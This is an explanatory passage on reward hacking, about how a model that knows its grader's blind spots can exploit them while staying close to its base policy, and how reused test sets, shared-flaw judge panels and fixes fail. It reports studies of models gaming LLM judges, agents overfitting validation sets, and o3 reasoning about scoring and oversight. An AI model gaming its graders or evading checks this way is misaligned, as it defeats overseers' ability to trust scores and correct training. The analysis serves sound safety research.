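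Suppose a grader gives 50 undeserved points to answers that end with one particular phrase out of 1,024, and each phrase is equally likely to be the one. A model with no information about the phrase has a 1 in 1,024 chance of using it in its first answer. Each truthful reply to a well-chosen yes/no question halves the number of possible phrases and doubles that chance. After five replies, 32 phrases remain and the chance is 1 in 32, about the same as the model would have had with 32 blind tries. After ten replies, only one phrase remains, so the model succeeds every time.

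### A blind spot of one in a billion

Suppose the base policy has probability p = 10⁻⁹ of producing an output in a grader's blind spot. Best-of-n sampling returns such an output with probability at most np, which is 10⁻⁶ for n = 1,000, so the blind spot is practically harmless if the search doesn't use knowledge of the grader's errors.

Suppose, however, that the model knows of the blind spot and puts 10 per cent of its probability there, spreading the other 90 per cent just as before. Within ten tries it hits the blind spot with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The KL divergence from the base policy is

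0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.84 − 0.09 = 1.75 nats.

Best-of-15 moves the policy just as far and returns an output from the blind spot about 15 times in a billion. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of the informed model's answers in the blind spot | KL from the base policy (nats) | Best-of-n with the same KL | Chance that this best-of-n returns a blind-spot output | Chance that the informed model hits it within ten tries |
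|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | less than best-of-2 | under 2 in a billion | 10% |
| 10% | 1.75 | n ≈ 15 | 15 in a billion | 65% |
| 50% | 9.7 | n ≈ 43,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 20.7 | n ≈ 2.7 billion | 93% | 100% |

The two kinds of search reach about equally far only in the last row. In the rows above it, a small KL distance does not mean small reach. The third row is a particular problem for anyone who treats 10 nats as a modest amount of optimisation, because a policy within that distance can exploit a one-in-a-billion flaw in half of its answers.

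*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual picture of reward hacking, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions unfamiliar to the grader. The informed model also goes to a rare region, but like the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct, it sends only a small share of its answers there, so its average distance from the base policy stays small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simpler case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the grader overrates by a full point. A policy that moves only 0.013 nats towards the overrated output has more proxy error than the base policy, while one that moves 0.280 nats away from it has less. Proxy error therefore depends on the direction a policy moves as well as the distance, and a model that knows the grader's errors knows which direction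 raises its score.

Wahi also reports a practical case in which a developer automatically revised a model's instructions and another model judged the results. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The example shows that a change of wording can exploit a grader on a large scale, although Wahi gives no KL divergence for the change, and nothing suggests that the model knew what the judge rewarded.

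### Why so few nats go so far

In this example, the informed policy for a given grader lies 1.75 nats from the base policy. If the model would diverge as much for any grader of this kind, wherever its blind spot lay, then its information usage is at most 1.75 nats, because mutual information never exceeds the average divergence from a fixed policy. By the rule that K nats are equivalent to e^K blind draws, 1.75 nats are equivalent to about six, which would find the blind spot with a probability of six in a billion. Yet the model finds it in one of every ten answers.

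This is because KL divergence and mutual information are averages. In the one answer in ten where the model aims at the blind spot, it picks an output that has become 10⁸ times as probable as before, a log-ratio of 18.4 nats. In the other nine, the log-ratio is slightly below zero, so the average is 1.75 nats. By these measures, a model that uses its knowledge only occasionally looks like one that knows almost nothing.

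Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explains how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose that an event has probability γ, and an analyst who has received k bits of information about the data tries to name an event that will turn out to be true. Some measures of information limit the log-ratio itself, in every case or nearly every case. If k is such a measure, the analyst's chance is at most about γ × 2ᵏ, so each bit at most doubles it. For ordinary mutual information, Smith gives only a far weaker guarantee:

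(k + 1)/log₂(1/γ).

In the blind-spot example, γ is 10⁻⁹ if each output is equally unlikely to lie in the blind spot of a grader of this make. When k is 2.5 bits, the first formula would give 6 in a billion, and the second gives 12 per cent. The informed model's 10 per cent is therefore close to the maximum under Smith's weaker guarantee.

When the tails are thin, K nats of mutual information and e^K blind draws have the same upper limit on the average error. But this exchange rate holds for the chance of hitting a rare blind spot only if K limits the log-ratio in nearly every case. The phrase example met this condition because the model had the same amount of knowledge every time it answered.

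Averages can also hide severe errors in a minority of answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound for a single fixed grader that has the same form as Russo and Zou's. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, no other policy can raise its average by more than σ√(2 KL), whatever algorithm produced that policy. The same argument bounds the average error, including for informed models. With normal errors, the most overrated billionth of outputs have errors above 6σ. A model that draws a tenth of its answers from that billionth raises the average error by about 0.6σ, well under Mroueh's ceiling of 1.9σ. A developer who tracked only the average would see mildly inflated scores, even though one answer in ten was overrated by more than 6σ.

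Other measures of distance reveal the shift. The chi-squared divergence takes the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the base policy. Mroueh shows that for best-of-n this divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 6.8 for n = 15. For the informed model, it is about ten million. A developer with access to both policies could also list the log-ratio of each sampled answer instead of averaging them. Answers near 18 nats would stand out if the others stayed near zero, though in a real model many harmless changes of style would also shift the log-ratios.

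### The grader as one draw from many

When a blind search draws a thousand answers at random and scores them with one fixed grader, the grader's error on each answer is random because the answer was drawn at random.

An informed model that writes a single answer requires a different source of randomness. A fixed grader's error on a fixed output is a constant, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. The theorem therefore applies only if the grader is treated as a random draw from the graders that the same process could have produced. For example, a developer might have trained the reward model on labels from other raters or started from another random seed, and programmers might have written a different twenty tests. The information usage then measures how much the model's choice of output depends on which grader it faces.

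This changes the meaning of σ. In blind search, σ is the spread of one grader's errors across outputs, whereas in the informed case it is the spread of different graders' errors on one output. The exchange rate of e^K assumes that these two spreads are equal, but they may differ.

More seriously, the bound covers only the difference between the error and its mean μ. Suppose that every reward model a developer could have trained gives 50 extra points for a list of references. A model that always adds a list then has an information usage of zero, because it would behave the same whichever of these graders it faced. It still gets 50 undeserved points each time, but those points are part of μ, which the theorem does not bound. Flaws of this kind are probably common. Wahi warns that the graders on a panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation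 against the same panel can expose its members' shared blind spots.

One could widen the population to include graders made in quite different ways, some of which ignore references. Knowing that this grader rewards references would then count as information. But the number of nats would depend on how common one assumes such graders are, so a figure like "twenty nats of knowledge" reflects that assumption as well as the model.

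To measure information usage directly, a developer would have to produce many graders by the same process, let the model learn about each one in the usual way, and record how its answers change. Russo and Zou did something similar for a standard regression method in a simulation, where they could easily resample the data. This would be expensive with large models and reward models.

### A ceiling that needs thin tails

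The bound is an upper limit on the average error, which may be much smaller. In the phrase example, the errors are sub-Gaussian with a scale of about 13.4 points, according to a formula for rare yes/no events that Russo and Zou quote. If the model knows the favoured phrase, the bound is less than a hundredth of a point above the true bias of 49.95 points. If the model has narrowed it down to 32 phrases, the bound is 35 points and the true bias is 1.5.

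A selection can also use a lot of information about the errors without producing bias. Russo and Zou describe a procedure that uses the error of one item to decide which of the other items to select. The choice depends entirely on the errors, so the information usage is about ln m, but if the errors are independent of one another there is no bias. A model that used its knowledge to avoid overrated answers could have a high information usage and a negative bias, which the theorem allows because it limits only the size of the bias. Twenty nats make an error of 6σ possible, but whether the model seeks such an error depends on what it is trying to do.

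The bound on the bias is larger when the errors have heavier tails. Russo and Zou extend their result to sub-exponential errors, for which the condition on e^(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)) holds only when |λ| < 1/b. The bias is then at most bI + σ²/(2b), so it can grow in proportion to the information instead of its square root. With b and σ both equal to 1 and 20 nats of information, the bound is 20.5, compared with 6.3 for sub-Gaussian errors. Neither bound applies to errors with a power-law tail.

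A different difficulty arises when errors have a fixed range, as with the date function, where the error lies between −1 and 1. That range guarantees only that σ is at most 1, and with σ = 1 the ceiling exceeds the largest possible error once I exceeds half a nat. Beyond that point the bound on the average error gives no information, and it is more useful to measure how often the model hits the blind spot. Reward models fit the theorem better in this respect because most of them, as Mroueh points out, have no upper limit on the score.

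### False beliefs and shared training

A belief about the grader counts as information only to the extent that it varies with the grader. If a model believes that the favoured phrase is number 17, whichever grader it faces, it will be right once in 1,024 cases, as often as a model that picks at random, however confident it is. By contrast, if a model always mistakes the grader's least favourite phrase for its favourite, its choices carry a lot of information that anyone who noticed the pattern could use, but the model itself gains nothing from it.

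A model's answers may also carry information about the grader's errors even if the model has no beliefs about the grader. Mroueh notes that reward models are typically language models themselves. The policy and the reward model may therefore have learned from much of the same text, or even have started as copies of the same model. If that text repeats a popular misconception about history, the policy will tend to state it as fact and the reward model will tend to accept it. With different text, both might have been right, or both wrong about something else. The policy's answers therefore vary with the grader's errors, which is all that mutual information requires.

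If the policy and the grader are connected only through a shared body of text D, the information usage is at most the mutual information between D and the grader's errors, which can be small even when D is enormous. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who picks the biological marker with the highest variance and then reports its average. The choice depends heavily on the data, but for normally distributed measurements the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so the information usage is zero and there is no bias. Likewise, a policy and a grader can learn grammar from the same books without sharing any errors.

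A language model and a reward model built from similar text share some errors, so the premise that the policy generates candidates independently of the grader's errors is probably never exactly true. Hiding every detail of the grader from the model removes one source of dependence, but the model will still produce the shared errors without searching for them.

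## How feedback from a grader teaches a model where it errs

A model can begin training with no information about its grader's errors and still end up exploiting them, because each score depends partly on those errors. Statisticians have worked out how quickly this can happen in a simpler setting, where an analyst scores one classifier after another on the same test set.

Suppose a test set contains n items with known answers. A classifier's accuracy on those items is the proxy score U, and its accuracy on all items of that kind is the true value V. The proxy error X is the difference between the two, which arises from the random choice of test items. If the analyst chose the classifier without any information about the test set, X averages zero and has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point for 10,000 items.

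*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares an analyst who fixes k classifiers in advance with one who chooses each classifier after seeing the scores of the earlier ones. With n test examples, the largest error in the first analyst's scores is at most of the order of √(log k / n), while the second analyst's can reach the order of √(k / n). Ignoring constants, k submissions chosen using earlier scores can therefore produce as large an error as about e^k guesses fixed in advance.

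### A majority vote of random guesses

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised an attack on yes/no problems that reaches the second rate. Imagine a competition with 10,000 hidden labels, each the result of a fair coin toss, so that no classifier can have a true accuracy other than 50 per cent. The organiser never reveals a label and returns only the overall accuracy of each submission. In one version of the attack, a contestant proceeds as follows:

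1. Submit 900 lists of random labels and write down their scores.
2. Keep every list that scored above 50 per cent. In every list that scored below, flip all the labels, so that a score of 49.6 becomes 50.4.
3. For each item, take the label that the majority of the 900 lists now give it.
4. Submit the result.

A random list's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its average distance from 50 per cent is √(2/π) times that, or 0.40 points. After the flipping, each list is therefore right on any given item with a probability of about 0.504. Of the 900 votes on an item, 453.6 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 450 votes are right, and 450 is 0.24 standard deviations below the average. The majority is therefore right on about 59.5 per cent of the items.

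On new items the 900 votes are still coin tosses, so the true accuracy is still 50 per cent and the proxy error is 9.5 points. The best single list out of 900 scores about 51.6 per cent. A contestant who submitted only random lists would need around 10⁸⁰ of them to expect one to score 59.5 per cent.

In general, the vote scores Φ(√(2k/(πn))), which exceeds one half by about √(k/n)/π when k is small compared with n. Feldman and colleagues improve the attack by weighting each list according to its score. The table shows how both versions perform on 10,000 items.

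| Submissions (k) | Best single list | Majority vote | Vote weighted by score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 900 | 51.6% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 50% |
| 3,600 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 72.6% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 50% |

All 900 lists come from blind search, since the contestant draws them without looking at any score. Only the final submission uses the scores, but using them once is enough to make it badly overrated. Limiting the number of random draws would not have revealed the danger, because none of the drawn lists is badly overrated.

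### From test sets to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also combines past scores into a new policy. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and the grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Over many steps, the model's weights accumulate information from the scores, much as the vote does, even if the model has no beliefs about the grader.

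*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a simple case in which a language model judge replaced an exact check of answers to school maths problems. The judge's scores rose sharply during training, but true accuracy peaked early. The model being trained had learned to add unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, which the judge rewarded.

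The analogy with test sets is loose, however. The contestant exploits sampling noise, which is specific to the 10,000 items. A judge that rewards unnecessary brackets will presumably do so on new prompts too, so the policy can learn the flaw on some prompts and use it on others. The rate √(k/n) therefore does not predict how fast reward hacking develops. A systematic flaw can be much easier to learn than noise. The typical random list differs from 50 per cent by only 0.4 points, whereas the 50 undeserved points for a list of references show up in a single comparison.

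True value can also rise during training, while the contestant's stays at 50 per cent. Much of the feedback from a reasonable grader teaches the model the task, and the model learns the grader's flaws at the same time.

Finally, the vote produces a list the contestant has never submitted, whereas reinforcement learning mostly changes the probabilities of outputs the policy already samples. This difference is the basis of a serious objection.

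### An exploit must first be sampled

According to the exploration objection, training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries. If an exploit has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per episode, the expected number of occurrences in ten million episodes is 0.01, and there is a 99 per cent chance that it never occurs.

The objection is sound for a policy that knows nothing about its grader, and recent evidence suggests that even if such a policy occasionally found a loophole, it would not matter much. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, rewarded only by a judge. They studied 14 families of worthless answers, such as near-empty strings and bare claims of correctness. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced answers from each family and how often the judge accepted them. They multiplied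 these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded responses per step, which they call the family's exposure.

The ordinary policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs whose starting rates had not been deliberately raised showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rates by replacing some of the fine-tuning examples with the worthless answers. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these policies, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the rate at which the policy produced each pattern would have predicted it in 2. Each successful pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before exploitation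 set in, so a single rewarded response would not have been enough.

The objection's weakness is that it treats the probability of 10⁻⁹ as fixed. If understanding the grader raised it to 10⁻⁴, ten million episodes would contain 1,000 expected hits, each of which training could reinforce. That is more than any pattern needed in these experiments, but the comparison is rough because the hits would be spread thinly. The exposure would be at most 0.026 rewarded responses per step, while the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92. Runs of 300 steps can't show whether such sparse rewards would eventually lead to exploitation. If the model tried the exploit in one answer in ten, as in the earlier blind-spot example, the exposure could be as high as 26.

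An exploit can also become more probable without the model understanding its grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that if even a tiny share of the fine-tuning data shows hacking, it can lead to reward hacking during later reinforcement learning, in models that otherwise remain robust. A grader that gives partial credit can have a similar effect. If an exploit consists of three unusual steps, each with probability one in a thousand, a policy will take all three once in a billion answers. But if each step raises the score by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time, and in ten million episodes each would occur about 10,000 times. Something like this may have happened in *Gaia2* (2026), where an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls until the judge was overwhelmed and passed wrong answers.

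Lyu and colleagues' results only partly support the reply. They show that exploitation depends on how often the policy produces an exploit, but the experimenters raised that rate by fine-tuning, not by giving the policy any understanding of its judge. *Countdown-Code* has the same limitation, since its models learned from demonstrations. The dose effect in Lyu and colleagues' study also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

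Task difficulty matters too. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. When seven of eight answers fail and the eighth is an accepted exploit, the exploit's advantage is about 2.5, the largest possible in a group of eight. If most honest answers also pass, its advantage is small. A model that tried a known flaw only when it couldn't solve the problem would therefore be trying it where reinforcement is strongest.

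### Why ordinary reuse does less harm

Feedback does not always lead to the worst case, since popular benchmarks have not become useless after years of use. Some researchers expected that they would. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the paper that founded the statistical theory of reused data, cited competitions on the platform Kaggle as clear evidence that contestants overfit to reused test sets.

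Two groups later checked this with new data. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, mainly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. Models that ranked higher on the old sets generally did so on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public scores with scores on unused data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), whose authors had worried about the problem, describes these findings as a deep surprise.

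Automated searches have produced similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of learning algorithms and found no harm from overfitting to the validation score in about 60 per cent of runs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents based on Claude Opus train models on eight datasets. The agents submitted their models to the same validation set, in some cases over several hundred iterations. On all eight datasets, the models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on data held out for checking.

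One likely reason is that ordinary researchers choose between strategies that differ by much more than the noise. Bertran and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave the agents only one bit of feedback per submission, telling them whether they had beaten their previous best. The agents did as well as before on held-out data, or slightly better, so they had apparently made little use of the fine detail in the scores, which gives the majority vote its advantage.

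A second reason is that successful strategies can be described briefly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposes a bound on overfitting that depends on how briefly one could describe a model to an expert who has never seen results from the test set. If a strategy always fits one of M descriptions fixed in advance, an analyst can choose among at most M classifiers, and the error is of the order of √(log M / n) however she searched. Bertran and colleagues tested this by passing descriptions of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) to fresh agents without access to the validation set. These agents matched or came close to the original score in 38 of 41 cases. A majority vote of random lists has no short description, because it depends on 900 arbitrary lists and their scores.

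Having more possible labels can also make the noise harder to exploit. With a thousand labels instead of two, a random guess is seldom right, so its score reveals less. Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet, which started from a good model's predictions, gained only about 3 per cent with 5,000 submissions. They think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to mount such an attack by accident.

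But the same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score at all costs and gave them direct access to the validation data. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had validation results more than 10 per cent better than their held-out results. Since the instruction, the access and sometimes the data changed together, the experiment can't show how much the instruction contributed. It does show that the agents' earlier restraint wasn't due to an inability to overfit.

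This evidence weakens the claim that feedback inevitably produces large errors, but it concerns only sampling noise. A judge that accepts unsupported claims of correctness will accept them on new problems too, so a replication like Recht and colleagues' would not reveal the problem unless it also replaced the judge. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the policy directly towards whatever the grader rewards, unlike a researcher who picks a familiar architecture and looks for a clear improvement.

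### Fresh and hidden tests

The surest way to restore independence is to score the final output on tests that played no part in producing it. On 10,000 fresh labels, the majority vote would score within a point of 50 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Twenty new date pairs would likewise expose a lookup table that contains only the first twenty. But once a developer uses the result to choose the next model, the tests are no longer fresh. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, note that the amount of data must then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

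Hiding the tests while still returning scores is much weaker. The contestant in the voting example never sees a label.

In programming tasks, held-out tests seem to work fairly well against crude exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, found no outright reward hacks that passed all the tests, including the held-out ones, on unambiguous problems. But the benchmark's tests did not always cover the full intended behaviour, and some agents reward hacked even when they failed the visible tests. New tests by the same author may also miss the same cases as the old ones. If neither set of tests for the date function includes dates before 1900, a function that fails only on those dates will pass both.

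### Noisy and coarse feedback

An evaluator can release less information about old tests instead of collecting new ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method for this called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely on a training set but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm. For each quantity she asks about, the algorithm compares its average on the two sets. If the averages are close, it only confirms that they are. Otherwise it returns an estimate with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit to the training set too many times.

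Leaderboards can use a simpler rule. In the Ladder, introduced by Blum and Hardt, a submission gets a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Suppose the record in the voting example is 50 per cent and the margin is 2 points. A random list then gets a new score only if it is at least 4 standard deviations above average, and the chance that any of 900 lists is that far above average is about 3 per cent. Most likely the contestant gets the same reply 900 times and cannot tell which lists to keep and which to flip.

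*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) demonstrates an attack that causes a major bias in the original Ladder, and shows that adding random noise defeats the attack. The noisy version's error bound also shrinks faster, as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder's advantage can disappear when a benchmark reports several criteria. Different weightings of the criteria produce different winners, so many more submissions count as improvements and reveal something about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only as log k, but if the number of criteria grows as log k, the test set must grow as √k. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a majority vote over random divisions of the prompts between two models. When the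 attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, the vote came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49 per cent of trials on average. This rose to 95 per cent when the attacker also saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

Thresholdout and the Ladder have a more basic limitation when applied to graders used in training. They keep a score on the test set close to the average score that the same grader would give on the whole population of items, but they do not bring that average closer to the true value. The judge in Lyu and colleagues' runs gave only one bit of feedback per answer, accept or reject, and the policies still learned its flaws. Adding random noise to the scores also leaves flaws detectable, because the noise averages out. If the noise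 has a standard deviation of 10 points, a systematic bonus of 5 points for answers with some feature still stands out at three standard errors after 72 answers with the feature and 72 without it. The developer could withhold most scores, as the Ladder does, but reinforcement learning needs them to teach the task.

### Several graders at once

Systematic flaws call for a different grader. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training against several reward models at once. Suppose an exploit has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each of three graders, and a developer accepts only answers that all three approve. The exploit passes one time in a million if the graders' flaws are unrelated, but one time in a hundred, the same as with a single grader, if all three have the same flaw.

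Lyu and colleagues' audit found a weakness shared by three judges, which accepted the same near-empty answer as correct on 63, about 69 and 85 per cent of problems. The judges range from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, but all belong to the Qwen family of models or descend from it. Another judge, xVerify, which has only half a billion parameters, accepted each tested string on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. Adding xVerify to a panel would probably protect far better against these patterns than adding another judge with the shared weakness.

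A developer can also keep some graders out of training and use them only as a check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria during training, and a separate panel of judges scored the same answers without influencing the training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, which agreed with the panel's majority on 76 to 82 per cent of verdicts, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of verdicts. The model exploited it less, but throughout training the panel rejected a noticeable fraction of the criteria that this judge newly credited.

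The gap between the two scores probably understates the problem, because an exploit counts as a real improvement wherever the panel shares a flaw with the training judge. Keeping the panel out of training prevents the policy from learning the panel's errors through the panel's scores, but an informed model may still guess them, as with any secret grader.

### Repairing the grader during training

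Developers who notice an exploit can fix the grader and continue training. After the agent in *Gaia2* learned to overwhelm its judge with code, the developers added a check on the answers' style. They report that this prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

When a grader has many flaws of similar exposure, repairing them one at a time mostly changes which one the policy learns next. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still learned the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had learned before, and another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps.

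Repairs to a judge can overfit to the cases used to develop them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed exactly with human labels in 80 per cent of cases on a subset of 15 code directories. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same instructions produced exact agreement in only 51.9 per cent of cases. The developers had used the subset as a grader, and its score overstated how well the judge worked, just as a judge's score can overstate how well a policy works.

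A more systematic approach is to retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning, using new human judgements of the current policy's outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round because the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the gains shrank over time, and policies carried over from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

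*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a less favourable outcome, which it calls co-adaptation. The policy adapts to the grader, and the developer updates the grader on the policy's new outputs. If the people or models supplying the new judgements miss the same flaw as the old grader, the policy produces more outputs with that flaw and the next grader learns to score them highly. The policy and grader then share a blind spot, and their agreement looks like progress. New judgements help to the extent that whoever supplies them can recognise the flaw.

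In the iterated experiments, restarting each round from the base policy was the robust choice, though it limited how much the policy could improve. A restart removes what the policy learned from the old grader's scores, but not what the base model knew about graders before any of them scored it.

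## What turns awareness of a grader into a search for its errors

A language model has usually learned from its training text what unit tests are, how teachers mark essays and how reinforcement learning works before a developer scores any of its answers. This knowledge does not imply that the model will look for flaws in its own grader. Several terms describe what may lie between knowing about graders and exploiting one, and people often use them interchangeably.

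### Five terms

Situational awareness, the broadest term, covers what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, for example that it is a language model, that developers train it on scores, or that somebody may be monitoring it. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a particular input is a test. A model can recognise a test without knowing how it is scored.

Metagaming is a term from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines it for AI models as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". The definition applies whether the model is in training, in a test or in use. Suppose a prompt casts a model as a clerk who files safety logs. The model is still reasoning inside the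 story if it considers how the clerk's manager will react, but it is metagaming if it considers whether a program will search its answer for certain keywords.

A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test or being right about the oversight. In one transcript, a version of OpenAI's o3 speculated in detail about how its answer would be scored, but called its situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Metagaming also differs from the ability to recognize tests. It increased over a stretch of o3's training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked. They suggest that its propensity to reason about such things had changed, rather than its ability.

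*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring script in a test or a monitor in deployment. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

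Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, whatever the model knows. The formal definition in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) doesn't mention awareness either. It says a proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use the term both for training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward is flawed and for a model gaming the task in front of it. A model that cheats in a test may have learned persistence from good rewards and then persisted by cheating, rather than having learned to cheat from a flawed reward.

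### None of the last three implies another

Metagaming, reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other two. The first three cases in the table follow examples that Højmark and colleagues give in the paper and in a shorter version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). The last case is invented to illustrate their remark that a reward-seeker need not metagame if its beliefs about the grader come entirely from the story in the prompt.

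| Case | Metagaming | Reward-seeking | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding model always marks difficult tests to be skipped, out of habit | no | no | yes |
| A model works out how its answer will be scored, then does what the user wanted regardless | yes | no | no |
| A model guesses that a hidden grader checks for correctness, and works carefully for that reason | yes | yes | no |
| The prompt's story includes an editor who scores articles for clarity, and the model writes clearly to please the editor | no | yes | no |

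In a well-known example of reward hacking without awareness, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking, because the agent was not aware of its situation. Metagaming also occurs without much reward hacking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments during the part of o3's training in which metagaming increased.

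When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that does what the developer intends produce the same outputs, so it can be hard to tell them apart from the outside. Transcripts sometimes help. In a test designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the instructions told a version of o3 not to use code for its calculations. The model reasoned that someone could inspect the conversation and see that it had run code, and concluded that it had better obey. This is good behaviour, but it was at least partly due to oversight.

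Other transcripts are more ambiguous, because a model that rejects the grader named in its prompt may still be trying to please a different grader that it imagines behind the test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model identified a grader's stated preference as a trap and followed the developer's leadership instead. In another, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

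### From awareness to exploitation

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses when an AI system will exploit a helper, meaning another model that trains or checks it. Exploitation is more likely if the system has an incentive, for instance because the helper supplies its training signal, or if it has gained situational awareness. It also depends on the system's ability. For a model's awareness of its grader to lead to an exploit that nobody wanted, five conditions have to hold:

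1. The model represents the grader.
2. Its beliefs about the grader's errors are accurate.
3. It lets those beliefs guide its actions.
4. It can produce an output in the blind spot.
5. That output differs from what was intended.

A model that doesn't represent its grader can't have beliefs about the grader's errors, so the first condition can't quite fail alone. The nearest case is a model that knows people in a hurry tend to trust answers with a list of references, and could easily add one. But it takes the exchange for an ordinary conversation and doesn't reason about a grader. A policy can still exploit a grader it doesn't represent, as the boat did, because training on the scores can find the exploit. The chain describes one route to exploitation, in which the model directs the search itself.

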